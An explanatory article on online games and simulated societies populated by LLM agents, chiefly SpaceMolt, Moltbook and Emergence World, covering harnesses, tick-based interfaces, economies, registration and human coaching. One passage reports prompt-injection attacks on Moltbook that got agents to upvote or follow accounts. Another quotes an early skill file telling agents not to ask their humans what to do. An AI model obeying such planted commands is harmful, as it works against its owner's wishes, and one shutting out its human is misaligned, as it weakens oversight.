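# Games and simulated worlds populated by language model agents, with people as observers or coaches

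## What these worlds are and where they came from

Since early 2026, people have been able to send AI agents into online games and simulated societies where the agents act and people watch or advise. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these worlds are public, and anyone with an agent can send it in. Others are experiments that a laboratory or company fills with its own agents.

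SpaceMolt, a text-based space game for many players at once, is the best-documented public example. Its creator, Ian Langworth, described it in *SpaceMolt*, a blog post from February 2026, as "a digital ant farm where everyone brings their own ants". A person opens a free account on the SpaceMolt website, receives a registration code and passes it to an agent. The agent works from SpaceMolt's skill file, a text document with instructions for joining the world and acting in it. It first asks the person, "What playstyle interests you?", and offers a short list: miner or trader, explorer, pirate, infiltrator, builder. If the answer is "miner", the agent reads the game's mining guide, invents a character, picks an empire to belong to and registers with the code. In the skill file's example of a first trip, the ship leaves its station, flies to an asteroid belt, mines ore, flies back, sells the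 ore and refuels. Later the person can read the agent's notes on its goals and progress in the "Captain's Log".

### Agents, worlds and the people around them

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An LLM agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, calls a tool (a command such as "mine" or "sell"), reads the result and chooses the next call. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, memory and tools and runs the loop. It can take real work to build. When the startup investor Y Combinator wanted agents that could play the survival game Minecraft for hours, its team found no suitable harness and wrote one. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), the agents needed ways to observe their surroundings, remember things, act, send messages, and write and run scripts.

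A world is the shared environment, with rules and stored state, in which several agents act. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Another rule determines what the agent observes after each action, and a reward R(s, a) gives each step a numerical score, with later rewards counting for less. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state directly. In SpaceMolt, for example, an agent has to query its cargo, its location and the local market separately and combine the answers.

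This definition suits one agent with a score to maximise. In a shared world, many agents change the same state, so each one's situation depends on what the others have just done, and often nobody has defined a score. Li and colleagues themselves consider existing environments poorly suited to multi-agent settings.

A persistent world keeps running without being reset between tasks or sessions. An agent that logs out of SpaceMolt and returns a week later still has its ship and credits, but the other agents have kept trading and fighting in the meantime. A tick is the fixed time step at which a world carries out queued actions. SpaceMolt's *Game Features* lists a tick of 10 seconds and a limit of one game action per player per tick, so a fast model cannot get ahead simply by issuing more commands.

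People can have four roles in these worlds. An observer watches agents and gives them no input. A coach advises or directs an agent in words but leaves the actions to it. An operator supplies, configures and pays for an agent. An administrator runs the world and can change its rules or state. The SpaceMolt website calls its human participants "observers and coaches", but the person with the registration code is also an operator, since they supply the agent and pay to run it. Langworth was the game's first administrator and had private commands for giving credits, teleporting and broadcasting to the players.

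An operator's influence is easy to miss because much of it comes before the agent enters the world. On Moltbook, an internet forum for agents, owners shape their agents with plain-text files such as SOUL.md. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that these files stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook cannot access them. Anyone studying the forum from outside therefore has only the agent's posts, without the owner's instructions behind them.

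### From Smallville to SpaceMolt

The first well-known town of LLM agents was Smallville, which Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). It was a small cartoon town with a café, a park, a college and 25 inhabitants, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each inhabitant began as one paragraph of biography.

The main technical problem was memory. The model could read only a limited amount of text at once, far less than an inhabitant piled up over two days of game time. Park and colleagues therefore stored every experience as a sentence in a list, and for each decision the software picked out the memories with the highest score:

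score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms (tidying a room got a 2, asking someone on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The software scales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the model also wrote "reflections", general conclusions that it stored as new memories. One agent was given the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and five agents using this system turned up at the café at the right time.

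People using Smallville could watch, question an inhabitant while posing as someone such as a reporter, or give it orders as its "inner voice". They could also change the state of an object, for example making a stove burn, or enter the town as a character themselves. Most later worlds gave people only some of these powers. Park and colleagues caution that when they write that an agent goes somewhere or does something, this is shorthand, and they compare their agents to animated Disney characters. The same caution applies to all the later worlds.

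The company Altera then scaled up the idea in *Project Sid* (2024), running societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft. Its harness ran about ten modules in parallel, including memory, goals, speech and movement, so that an agent could talk while it worked. But parallel modules can contradict each other. In the report's example, an agent called Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module answers "Sure thing!" while her action module picks "explore", and Bob goes off to mine without the pickaxe he was promised. To prevent this, Altera used a central controller that makes each high-level decision once, from a filtered summary, and passes it to the other modules.

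Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server and left agents unresponsive at times, so the large-scale findings, on how fashions and a parody religion spread, come from a single run with 500. Most of the other experiments were much smaller, with villages of 30 agents run for 20 minutes or 50 agents run for a little over four hours. Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reported that groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement, and that the makers had to add mechanisms to break the loops.

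The builders of Smallville and Project Sid supplied every agent. But in the winter of 2025–26, a free, open-source assistant now called OpenClaw gave large numbers of people their own agents, which could use the web and follow written instructions. On 28 January 2026 the technologist Matt Schlicht (profiled that week in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box*) launched Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. By 2 February the site was reporting more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected data from the site's first two months, found only about 175,000 distinct agents.

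Langworth started SpaceMolt within about a week of Moltbook's launch. Langworth was struck that a capable agent could be told in one sentence to go to a website and start posting, and would work out the rest, and thought the same might be true of a game. Langworth built the first version in a weekend, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to write the software. Other people were doing similar things. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) mentions a directory that already listed more than 50 destinations for agents, including games.

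Laboratories and companies went on building closed worlds alongside the public ones. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents at a time into a simulated town for 15 days and repeated this with different models. In October 2026 two groups published Minecraft runs. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe four Google DeepMind agents with one instruction, to defeat the dragon that serves as the game's final opponent. Y Combinator's run, Civ50, gave 50 agents three hours and the goal "Build a thriving civilization." (The Google DeepMind run has an "Observer", but this is a fifth AI agent that checks the players' claims and reports on the game.)

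### Sorting the worlds

These projects look alike on screen, and differ a good deal in what an outsider can learn from them. Four questions separate them.

These worlds differ in who supplies the agents, whether entry is open or closed, whether the world is reset, and what people may do while the agents are acting. A laboratory that supplies all the agents knows each one's model and instructions, which the administrator of a public game generally does not. Open entry brings in variety, but it also means newcomers can arrive at any moment. If every run starts from the same state, researchers can repeat it and compare the results. A persistent world has only one history, so nobody can rerun it to see whether it would turn out the same way.

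| World | Who supplies the agents? | Entry | Reset? | What may people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceMolt | The public | Open, with a registration code | No | Watch, coach, run one agent or many |
| Moltbook | The public | Open, with an access key | No | Watch, configure and instruct their own agents; possibly post through them |
| Emergence World | The researchers | Closed | Yes, same starting state for each run | Researchers set roles and rules beforehand, and can stage shocks |
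| Google DeepMind's Minecraft run | The researchers | Closed | New random world for the run | Researchers watch, and can pause or stop the run |
| Civ50 (Minecraft) | The researchers | Closed | One run of three hours | Researchers set the goal and study the records |

The Moltbook entry in the last column is vague because published descriptions of the site conflict. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society of agents with no human users taking part, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that the site does not check whether an account belongs to an autonomous agent, an agent directed by a person, or a person. Agents register with a key, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that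 some people appeared to be posing as AIs.

There is also some evidence that agents write at least some of the comments on Moltbook themselves. The Astral Codex Ten post *Best Of Moltbook* describes asking an agent to take part and getting comments much like everyone else's. It also points out that comments arrived too quickly for people to have typed them all. It supposes that human prompting ranges from "Post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. So Moltbook probably holds a mixture of writing by agents and writing dictated by people, in unknown proportions, and the "agent-only" label describes how the site is meant to work.

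### Why people build them

People build these worlds partly for fun. The SpaceMolt website describes the game as an artistic and experimental project, free to play, with a currency that has no value outside it. Langworth also argued that using agents makes a large online game easier to launch. Such games usually need artwork, a story and a crowd of other players who are always there. Agents need no graphics, a model can write the story, and the crowd stays for as long as people keep their agents running. Spectators can enjoy these worlds too, and Y Combinator streams a newer colony of 25 agents live on Twitch.

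Researchers more often want a harder test for their models. Akkil and colleagues complain that most evaluations of agents resemble exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours, whereas companies want agents that run for weeks. A survival game is an easy way to create a long task. Faldor and colleagues chose Minecraft because reaching the dragon takes thousands of interdependent steps, and they argue that large software projects demand the same planning and coordination. *Project Sid* goes further and describes the progress of a whole civilization as "the ultimate benchmark for AI agent ability".

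Other behaviour arises only in a group. Bob's trouble with the pickaxe began with Abby, so a test of Bob alone would find nothing wrong. Akkil and colleagues make the general point that a test of one agent alone cannot, by construction, show how agents from different companies influence each other or fail to coordinate. Operators will still release their agents among others that they do not control. Y Combinator gives a similar reason and compares the work to biology, where theory describes what could happen but people still have to observe what does happen.

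The argument is a sound criticism of isolated tests, but it does not show that a simulated town or a Minecraft colony is a good substitute for the real setting. A hungry agent in a shelter and a customer-service agent in a company may have little in common beyond the model. People keep talking to their agents in the public games, which raises the question, mostly absent from closed worlds, of how human guidance affects agents. Before opening SpaceMolt, Langworth wondered how agents that choose their own path would differ from those that humans micromanage, and the question of whether coached agents will outperform autonomous ones is still on the game's website.

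## How a world is built for language model agents

An agent in SpaceMolt plays through text rather than a screen, whether or not a person coaches it. It sends commands to a server, which determines when each one takes effect, and reads the text that comes back. The server holds the only authoritative record of every ship, cargo and price, so if an agent's notes mention a sale of ore that the server never carried out, the ore is still in the ship's hold.

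### One action from start to finish

Some SpaceMolt commands only read the world. These are queries, and the server answers them at once, at no cost in game time. Commands that change the world, such as mining or selling, are "mutations" and have to wait for a tick. Suppose a ship is at an asteroid belt and its agent is about to mine. Going by SpaceMolt's *Connections & Sessions*, the steps are as follows:

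1. The agent queries its ship and cargo, and learns that it has fuel and an empty hold.
2. The model writes a call to the "mine" command, and the harness sends it to the server.
3. The server checks whether this player already has an action waiting. If so, it returns an error and the agent has to try again after the tick. If not, the action joins the queue.
4. At the next tick, about ten seconds later at most, the server carries out the action and adds ore to the hold.
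5. Only now does the server send its reply, and the model chooses its next call.

A whole trip is a chain of such exchanges. The example in SpaceMolt's skill file has eight commands:

| Command | Ticks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Undock from the station | 1 | 1 |
| Travel to the asteroid belt | 2 | 3 |
| Mine | 1 | 4 |
| Mine again | 1 | 5 |
| Travel back | 2 | 7 |
| Dock | 1 | 8 |
| Sell the ore | 1 | 9 |
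| Refuel | 1 | 10 |

The skill file gives two ticks for the outward journey and no figure for the return, which takes the same time because the distance and speed are the same. The trip therefore lasts ten ticks, or about 100 seconds, and only two of those ticks produce ore. An agent that mines n times before turning back needs n + 8 ticks, so it spends n/(n + 8) of its time mining. That is 20% for two rounds of mining and 60% for twelve. A larger cargo hold therefore lets an agent spend more of its time mining, even with the same mining equipment. Leaving out the "undock" command doesn't shorten the trip, because the server then undocks the ship automatically, which also takes a tick.

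A slow model that takes 15 seconds to choose each command misses one tick in each of the seven gaps between the eight commands, so it finishes the same trip in 17 ticks.

The longer the journey, the longer the reply takes to arrive. Travel within a star system takes distance divided by ship speed, in ticks, and a jump to a neighbouring system takes (7 − speed) × 10 seconds, or 50 seconds for a ship of speed 2. The harness has to wait throughout, because the ship completes its journey even if the harness stops waiting, and an agent that assumes the command failed will be wrong about where it is. The documentation recommends allowing up to 600 seconds for a reply and checking the ship's status before repeating a command.

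### Why the interface is the hard part

An agent has to learn a game's controls from the descriptions of the commands and whatever its model's training covered about similar software, whereas a person can learn them by pressing buttons. SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) describes getting agents to play reliably as the developers' biggest ongoing challenge, ahead of building the galaxy or the economy.

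One early problem was the word "token", which the server used for each new player's password. The password only worked together with a username, but in web programming "token" usually means a bearer token, a secret string that is enough on its own to log in. Langworth found that most models assumed this meaning and tried to log in without a username. The current skill file uses the word "password" instead.

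The way agents connect went through several versions in under three weeks. At launch, on 31 January 2026, agents could connect only through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. They had to format each command correctly in JSON, a structured text format. The developers then added MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard that lets a model find and call outside tools. An MCP server lists its tools, with a description and the required inputs for each. The harness shows this list to the model, and the model calls a tool by name. Langworth considered MCP the most reliable way for agents to play. The developers later added an ordinary web interface over HTTP for agents that could not keep a connection open.

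In the first MCP version, an agent submitted an action and then had to ask the server repeatedly whether the action was done, and each check used another step of the model's loop. Version 0.92 made the results synchronous, so the server holds its reply until the action finishes, as in the mining example.

The next problem was the amount of documentation. The descriptions of the tools take up part of the model's context window, the text it can read at once, before the agent has made a move. Version 0.97 merged more than 60 commands into 11 tools, each with an "action" setting, so that "travel" and "mine" became two actions of the same tool. This cut the documentation from 98KB to 34KB. At roughly four characters per token (the chunks of text that models process and operators pay for), that is about 25,000 tokens reduced to 8,500. But the model can no longer see every command as a separate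 tool, and may have to use a tool's help to find the right action. By July 2026, the game had about 250 commands behind 16 tools, according to SpaceMolt (2026).

Replies can fill the context window too. In February the developers added raw data to the replies so that graphical displays could read them, but had to undo the change because it doubled context use for every MCP client (SpaceMolt, 2026). In March they shortened the market listing because it was flooding context windows (SpaceMolt, 2026). At busy stations, an agent using MCP now gets only the best prices and quantities for each item, and has to ask about a single item to see all its offers.

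MCP supplies the commands, and the skill file explains how to obtain and use them. An agent first checks whether it already has the SpaceMolt tools. If not, it offers to install them and asks the person to restart their AI program, since many programs load such tools only when they start. WebSocket is the second choice, and HTTP is the last resort. The agent must not write its own connection software or send its password to any other site. These instructions are in ordinary English, so the developers can revise them as easily as a web page, and a revision can change the behaviour of every agent that reads the file afterwards.

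### Keeping an agent playing

SpaceMolt's galaxy runs continuously, and had passed tick 500,000 by mid-April, according to *Month Two* (2026). But language models are built to answer a request and then stop. Langworth found chat programs the least effective players because they offered no easy way to continue without a person typing.

The remedy that worked best for Langworth was a short, crude script that sends the agent a prompt, waits until the agent stops, and sends the same prompt again, indefinitely. Programmers call this a "Ralph Wiggum" loop, after the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. The loop keeps an agent busy but gives it no record of what happened before, so an agent that starts a new session with an empty context window needs another way to find out what it was doing.

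SpaceMolt gives each agent a Captain's Log, which the server stores with the character. The log holds at most 20 entries of up to 30KB each, and adding an entry to a full log deletes the oldest one. When the agent logs in, the server shows it only the most recent entry. If an agent records its plans and then writes an entry about something else, it won't see the plans at its next login unless it looks up older entries. The skill file therefore stresses writing down current goals and merging old entries into summaries.

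Agents also have to maintain their connections. A login session expires after 30 minutes without a request, and the agent then has to log in again, but it keeps its ship and credits. Until a fix in March, Claude agents that connected through Anthropic's own MCP relay could get stuck after a server restart and stay stuck until the person started a new conversation (SpaceMolt, 2026). MCP has since moved away from sessions. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) replaces them with identifiers that the model passes in each call.

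In SpaceMolt, an agent that loses its connection can lose its ship. Like many online games, SpaceMolt penalises players who disconnect to escape a fight. Their ships stay in space for 30 ticks (five minutes) and can't shoot back. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent cheating, but it applies equally to an agent whose harness has crashed.

Drones are the only part of a player's fleet that doesn't need a new command each tick. According to SpaceMolt's *Reference*, an agent can write a short script for a drone, which then mines or stands guard every tick until somebody destroys or recalls it.

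### The galaxy and its economy

In the first days of SpaceMolt, a language model invented new star systems as the game ran. This was expensive and the results were unpredictable, so on the fifth day the developers replaced it with a conventional program, galaxygen. Every time it runs, galaxygen produces the same galaxy of about 500 systems, with the same borders, police zones and resources. A trade route that one agent records in its log will still be there for the next agent. The map is the only part of this world that an administrator could recreate exactly, because the prices, alliances and debts depend on what thousands of agents happened to do.

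Agents in SpaceMolt's galaxy have reasons to trade. Silicon ore, for instance, is found in the territory of two of the five empires but not in the central Solarian one. Deposits run down as agents mine them and recover slowly. But at first, players had few ways to trade. Stations bought and sold at fixed prices, and two players could exchange goods directly only if both were docked at the same station at the same time. Almost nobody managed this, according to *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (SpaceMolt, 2026).

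In February the developers gave each station an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The server matches the best price first and, between equal prices, the oldest offer. If one miner offers 20 units of iron at 5 credits each and another offers 20 at 6, a buyer who wants 30 units gets 20 at 5 credits and 10 at 6, for 160 credits in total. The second miner's other 10 units stay on the list. Neither miner has to be online. The server holds the goods or credits behind each offer in escrow, so nobody can promise them twice.

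The order book needed more buyers because the agents showed little demand for anything except bigger ships. The developers therefore gave each station a manager, a simple automated program (not a language model) with a million credits and the job of keeping the station's facilities running. The manager buys missing supplies, such as ore for a refinery or power cells for life support, and raises its bids as shortages get worse. It also sells what the station makes. It estimates a fair price by checking recent trades at the station first, then averages across the galaxy, then production costs, and finally a default value in a settings file.

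Within a day the system had stopped working. The managers calculated that their stations needed goods such as "quantum-stabilized alloy", which no player could make yet, and placed large buy orders for them at generous prices. The orders stayed open, so the credits behind them stayed in escrow, and soon 80% of every station's assets were tied up. The stations had little left to pay for the ordinary ore that agents were bringing in.

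The developers fixed this with two new rules. When a buy order has gone unfilled for long enough, the manager cuts it in half and spends the freed credits elsewhere. After five rounds of halving, only about 3% of the original order is left. The managers also split their orders into three price levels, with a high price for the minimum stock a station needs, a normal price for everyday supplies, and a low price at which the station buys twice as much. The developers reported that money was moving again within hours.

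In this episode, the miners failed to sell their ore because a program that nobody was watching was missing a rule. An observer who watched only the miners might well have blamed poor trading. The same difficulty arises whenever researchers study behaviour in such worlds, since a change in what agents do can start with the world just as easily as with the agents.

SpaceMolt's developers gave this economy considerable support, though they wrote that they had set none of its prices, which is fair as a description of individual trades. Automated traders at the five empire stations bought common ores at fixed prices. One of the team's own agents, a Claude agent named DriftMiner-7, placed low bids for common ores at every major station so that miners always had a buyer. These bids mattered for several days, until other buyers offered more and DriftMiner-7's orders went unfilled, which suggests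 that the market had begun to sustain itself. The developers have kept adjusting it. For example, a shipyard that cannot get its materials now posts delivery missions that pay 15% above the market rate, according to SpaceMolt (2026).

Such adjustments are constant. SpaceMolt (2026) dates release number 1,525 to 3 September, which works out at about seven releases a day since launch. An agent that returned after a month would find the same galaxy with noticeably different rules.

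### Emergence World

Emergence World simulates a town with far fewer agents than SpaceMolt but a much more elaborate daily life. It has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library, shops, homes and a police station, and more than 120 tools. According to Akkil and colleagues, the software writes a new prompt for each agent at the start of every turn. The prompt contains the time and weather, the other residents and where they are, the agent's role, relationships and memories, and scores from 0 to 100 for four needs. The agent then calls tools one at a time and ends its turn by naming its mood in two or three words.

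The tools come in three layers. About 30 core tools, for walking, talking, planning and keeping notes, are always available. Another 40 or so, such as those for hugging someone or editing a notice on the public billboard, appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 more depend on conditions in the world. For instance, an agent has to be in the library to use the research tools, and needs another agent's consent for some joint activities. On the first day, therefore, an agent cannot list everything it might do and has to explore the town to find out.

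The server enforces these conditions. If an agent calls a research tool from the town square, the call fails. Akkil and colleagues contrast this with a prompt instruction, which works only as long as the model follows it, and they recommend server-side checks as a safety measure for real deployments.

Only the prompt forbids the town's most serious crimes, and agents have working tools for punching, stealing and arson. The designers did this deliberately, to see whether agents would break the rules. But the prompt is not entirely clear. It lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore Influence, one of the four needs, and then states that physical violence is criminal. The agent in the role of Conflict Mediator is also instructed to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations". When this agent hits someone, it follows one instruction and breaks another,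 so the punch is weaker evidence of a model's own tendencies than it looks.

Energy is the most important need, because an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. To recharge, an agent has to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more mainly by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

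The agents can change their own laws. Any agent may submit a proposal, which passes with 70% approval. Akkil and colleagues give two versions of this rule. In their description of the platform, the 70% is of the agents present at the town hall, but in the town's constitution it is of all agents. With ten agents alive, the constitution requires seven votes, whereas the other version would require only three if four agents attended. In their published excerpts, proposals pass with six votes plus the proposer's own, which fits the constitution.

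A successful proposal can amend the constitution, move credits, create a new agent or remove an existing one. It can also add a tool, but an agent has to write the code and get it through review before everyone can use it. The officials who handle this work are also language model agents, invisible to the residents: a town hall administrator, a code reviewer, a blog reviewer and a news reporter who writes a daily paper. They act only when triggered, but their judgements of whether a proposal is clear or a blog post is good enough affect what residents can achieve. SpaceMolt's station managers follow rules, so they do not introduce this source of variation.

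Three memory systems carry information from one turn to the next. The episodic memory is an automatic, dated record of events and conversations, which the agent has to search to retrieve anything. The diary contains the agent's own summaries. The relationship record stores the agent's view of every other agent, including a label such as collaborator or rival and a level of trust. In Smallville, by contrast, the software scored the memories in a single list and picked out the relevant ones for the agent.

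The town uses New York City's weather, and agents can read real news and search the internet. This makes the setting more realistic but gives the researchers somewhat less experimental control, since a real news story might have led to a surprising turn of events. The researchers can switch these feeds off, and when they compared models, they gave every world the same weather and news schedules.

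### A harness for Minecraft

SpaceMolt and Emergence World were designed around language models, but Minecraft was made for people with a screen, a keyboard and quick reactions, so models need a much more extensive harness to play it. Y Combinator built an open-source harness, largely from existing parts, for its experiments with Olam Labs, a company that makes multi-agent environments for AI laboratories.

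The system is built on Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft player. Mineflayer provides nearby blocks and creatures as data, so the model doesn't need images of the game. The team built tools on top of it that a model can call to observe and act in the world. Pi, existing agent software, runs the agent loop. The team also drew on Mindcraft, an earlier project for playing Minecraft with language models. The resulting Minecraft player has roughly the abilities of a general assistant such as OpenClaw, including the ability to write and run its own scripts.

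Scripts matter because Minecraft runs in real time. A zombie can kill a player in the time a model takes to choose its next action, but a script can react at once or repeat a task a hundred times without calling the model. The Google DeepMind run made the most use of scripts. Faldor and colleagues gave their four agents only the standard Mineflayer library, and the agents wrote and debugged every program themselves. They produced 2,783 programs in about 27 hours, or one per agent every two to three minutes. Scripts also make raw action counts hard to compare between games, because a hundred broken blocks in Minecraft may come from one decision and a loop, while each mining action in SpaceMolt is normally a separate decision by the model.

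For the Civ50 colony, Y Combinator added three shared facilities to Minecraft: a directory of all 50 agents, private messages, and a common computer where any agent could read and write files. The agents used the computer for settlement plans with map coordinates, a ledger of food rations, and other records.

### What agents can see, remember, lose and say

These worlds differ most in four respects, and each has a visible effect on behaviour.

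| | SpaceMolt | Emergence World | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Results of queries, and events from a queue | A new summary of the town each turn | Nearby surroundings as data; a directory of all agents |
| Remember | Up to 20 log entries, the latest shown at login | Event record, diary and relationships | Files on a shared computer |
| Lose at death | Ship, equipment and cargo | Everything | The gear they carry |
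| Say | Chat, private messages, forum posts, notes | Speech, messages, blog posts, physical gestures | Private messages and shared files |

An agent playing SpaceMolt over MCP learns of an attack only when it checks for new events. The server keeps about 100 events per session and drops the oldest when the queue is full, so an agent busy mining can miss the warning. An agent on a WebSocket receives the same warning immediately. Two agents with the same model and instructions may therefore differ in how well they survive only because of how they connect. The developers have since narrowed some of these gaps. SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) describes a June change that lets agents receive updates whenever another ship arrives or leaves.

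The order in which agents are listed may affect how they organize themselves. Y Combinator reports that the Civ50 agents formed a hierarchy that followed the order of names in the directory, and that Ada, who was listed first, became their leader. This was a single run, so the match could be a coincidence or an effect of Ada's early messages. Repeating the run with the names shuffled would help show whether the order mattered.

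Shared memory spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. In Civ50, the agent in charge of food headed its list with the warning "Reported values, not live", because a colleague's hunger could have changed since the last entry. Private memory has other limits. SpaceMolt's developers describe an agent named GentleCorsair that introduces itself to the other players in nearly the same way every session, because it doesn't remember having done so before. They call this a personality, but it could equally be what the same model does whenever it gets the same prompt and an empty context.

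Worlds differ in what agents lose when they die, but agents may be cautious even when the penalty is small. In SpaceMolt, a player whose ship is destroyed loses the ship, its equipment and its cargo, all of which can be insured, but keeps its credits and skills. In Emergence World, death is permanent. Civ50 had the lightest penalty, since agents reappeared at once and lost only what they were carrying, yet after a deadly first night they spent most of their time hiding in shelters. They may have done so because each death added a line to a file named "death_log.md" on the dead agent's computer, or because models have learned from human writing to treat death as a disaster, whatever the rules of the game. The run cannot distinguish between these explanations.

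Speech is the easiest behaviour to record and the one builders prescribe most directly. SpaceMolt's skill file instructs agents to chat with players they meet, stay in character as a pilot, show emotion, and post on the forum at least once per session. A lively forum is therefore partly a sign that agents follow instructions. In Emergence World, any text outside a tool call is discarded unread, and the prompt urges agents to hug, kiss and flirt on the grounds that gestures are more memorable than words. The prompt also calls scientific exploration the "richest calling" in the town, so residents who take up research are following its recommendation.

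## How people register, direct and watch agents

An agent needs an account before it can play SpaceMolt, and the account is what ties it to a person. Going by SpaceMolt's *Accounts & Registration*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The person gives the agent a registration code from their dashboard, a private page on the SpaceMolt website for managing their agents.
2. The agent calls the "register" command with the code, a username and one of the five empires. It can never change the username or the empire.
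3. The server creates the player, logs it in and returns a random 256-bit password, written as 64 characters.
4. The server links the new player to the website account behind the code, and the player appears on the owner's dashboard.

A 256-bit password is impractical to guess, so the practical risks are losing it and leaking it. The agent is supposed to save it before doing anything else. In SpaceMolt's first days, losing the password meant losing the character. On 13 February 2026, the developers let owners reset the password from the dashboard, which cancels the old password.

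Password leaks were a more serious problem. An audit on ClawHub, a directory of skills for OpenClaw agents, found that the SpaceMolt skill recommended keeping the password in the Captain's Log or a local file, without warning about storing it as plain text. According to SpaceMolt, the server broadcast the text of log entries on a public event stream until 12 February, so any agent that had put its password in its log by then had made it public.

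Owners also need to protect the registration code, because any player a stranger registers with it will appear on the owner's dashboard. The owner can replace the code at any time, and the old one stops working immediately. Players created before the code system have no recorded owner, but they can log in and call "claim" with a code, which permanently links them to that code's owner.

One person may register as many players as they like with the same code. The documentation encourages this, suggesting a mining fleet with a scout, a hauler and a market-watcher. Each player gets only one action per tick, or 8,640 a day, but this doesn't cap an operator's total, so an operator with 200 players gets about 1.7 million actions a day.

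Population figures are also hard to interpret because one person can run many agents. SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) reported more than 3,400 registered agents in March, many of them extra characters in fleets run by the same people. Administrators can estimate the number of operators because their dashboard counts website accounts and linked players separately, but outsiders who see only usernames cannot.

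### What a sign-up proves

Registering a SpaceMolt player requires a valid code and logging in requires the password, but neither requires a language model. A person could register over HTTP by typing the short example command from the documentation into a terminal. On 20 February SpaceMolt's developers added visual panels that appear inside some AI programs, with Buy and Sell buttons that let a person trade under the agent's name. A web client also lets people log in with a single-use token. The server allows one connection per player, so a person who logs in as their agent disconnects it, though other players still see the same pilot.

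Moltbook ties agents to people more loosely. According to Fortune (2026), someone typically creates an OpenClaw agent and directs it to join, but the agent can register without a link to that person. One agent can also end up with several accounts. Astral Codex Ten describes a popular post in which an agent said it had registered a second account after forgetting the first. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site's first 1.5 million claimed agents had written a little over 124,000 posts, so at most about one in twelve had posted.

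MoltTribe, a similar site, asks for better evidence that an agent has an owner. When an agent registers, the site issues a code, the owner posts it on X, and the site verifies the agent within an hour. The registration form also has a field for the agent's "parent system", with the advice to "pick whatever feels right to you", so the answer is poor evidence of which model the agent runs on.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
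|---|---|---|
| SpaceMolt registration code | Whoever registered the player had the owner's code | Whether an agent, a script or a person is playing |
| SpaceMolt password | Whoever is connected can control the player | The same, and whether it changed since the last login |
| Moltbook access key | Whoever posted had the key | Who the owner is, and who wrote the text |
| MoltTribe's post on X | Someone with that X account vouches for the agent | Which model it runs on, and how much the owner dictates |

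Even an agent with an honest owner may be following someone else's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants commands in text that an agent will read, hoping the model will obey them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that found 506 such attacks in the site's first 72 hours, some of which could get an agent to upvote posts or follow accounts. Such an upvote would come from a real agent with a valid key but would not reflect its owner's wishes or its own goals.

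### Coaching an agent

The simplest way to direct an agent in SpaceMolt is to answer the skill file's question about playstyle. Even a one-word answer has a large effect, because since 20 February the skill file has pointed each agent to a guide for its playstyle. The guide covers which ships to buy, which skills to train and how to earn credits at each stage, and the agent is supposed to use it as its "roadmap".

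The answer also affects where the agent lives, because SpaceMolt's skill file recommends an empire for most playstyles. An early version recommended the Nebula empire for explorers, while a copy from 22 May recommends the Outer Rim. An agent cannot change its empire later, so a researcher who finds explorers clustering in Outer Rim space may only be seeing the effect of the file's recommendation.

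People can also direct an agent during a game; Langworth wrote before the public opening that an owner could interrupt at any time to do so. The instruction reaches the model as more text in its context window, alongside the game's replies and the skill file, and the model may give it more or less weight. It disappears when the session ends unless the agent writes it in its log or the harness saves it. DjangoMOO's *Running an Autonomous Agent*, the manual for a program that plays in another text-based world, says that a person can send instructions at any time and that the agent decides whether and how to act on them.

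Early press coverage instead suggested that people had little part once play began. Ars Technica's *No humans allowed* (9 February 2026), as quoted in Briefly's *No humans allowed*, reported that the skill file told agents not to seek guidance from their human controllers once they got going. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* (2026) went further, saying there "should be no human interaction whatsoever" after the choice of faction.

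Old copies of the skill file largely settle the matter. The early one instructs the agent, "Do not ask your human what to do next", and describes the relationship as "You decide. You act. They watch." This copy has no date, but its text almost certainly dates from before 12 February, which fits with Ars Technica's report. It allows log entries of 100KB, a limit that the developers cut to 30KB on 12 February, and it warns that nobody can recover a lost password, which stopped being true a day later.

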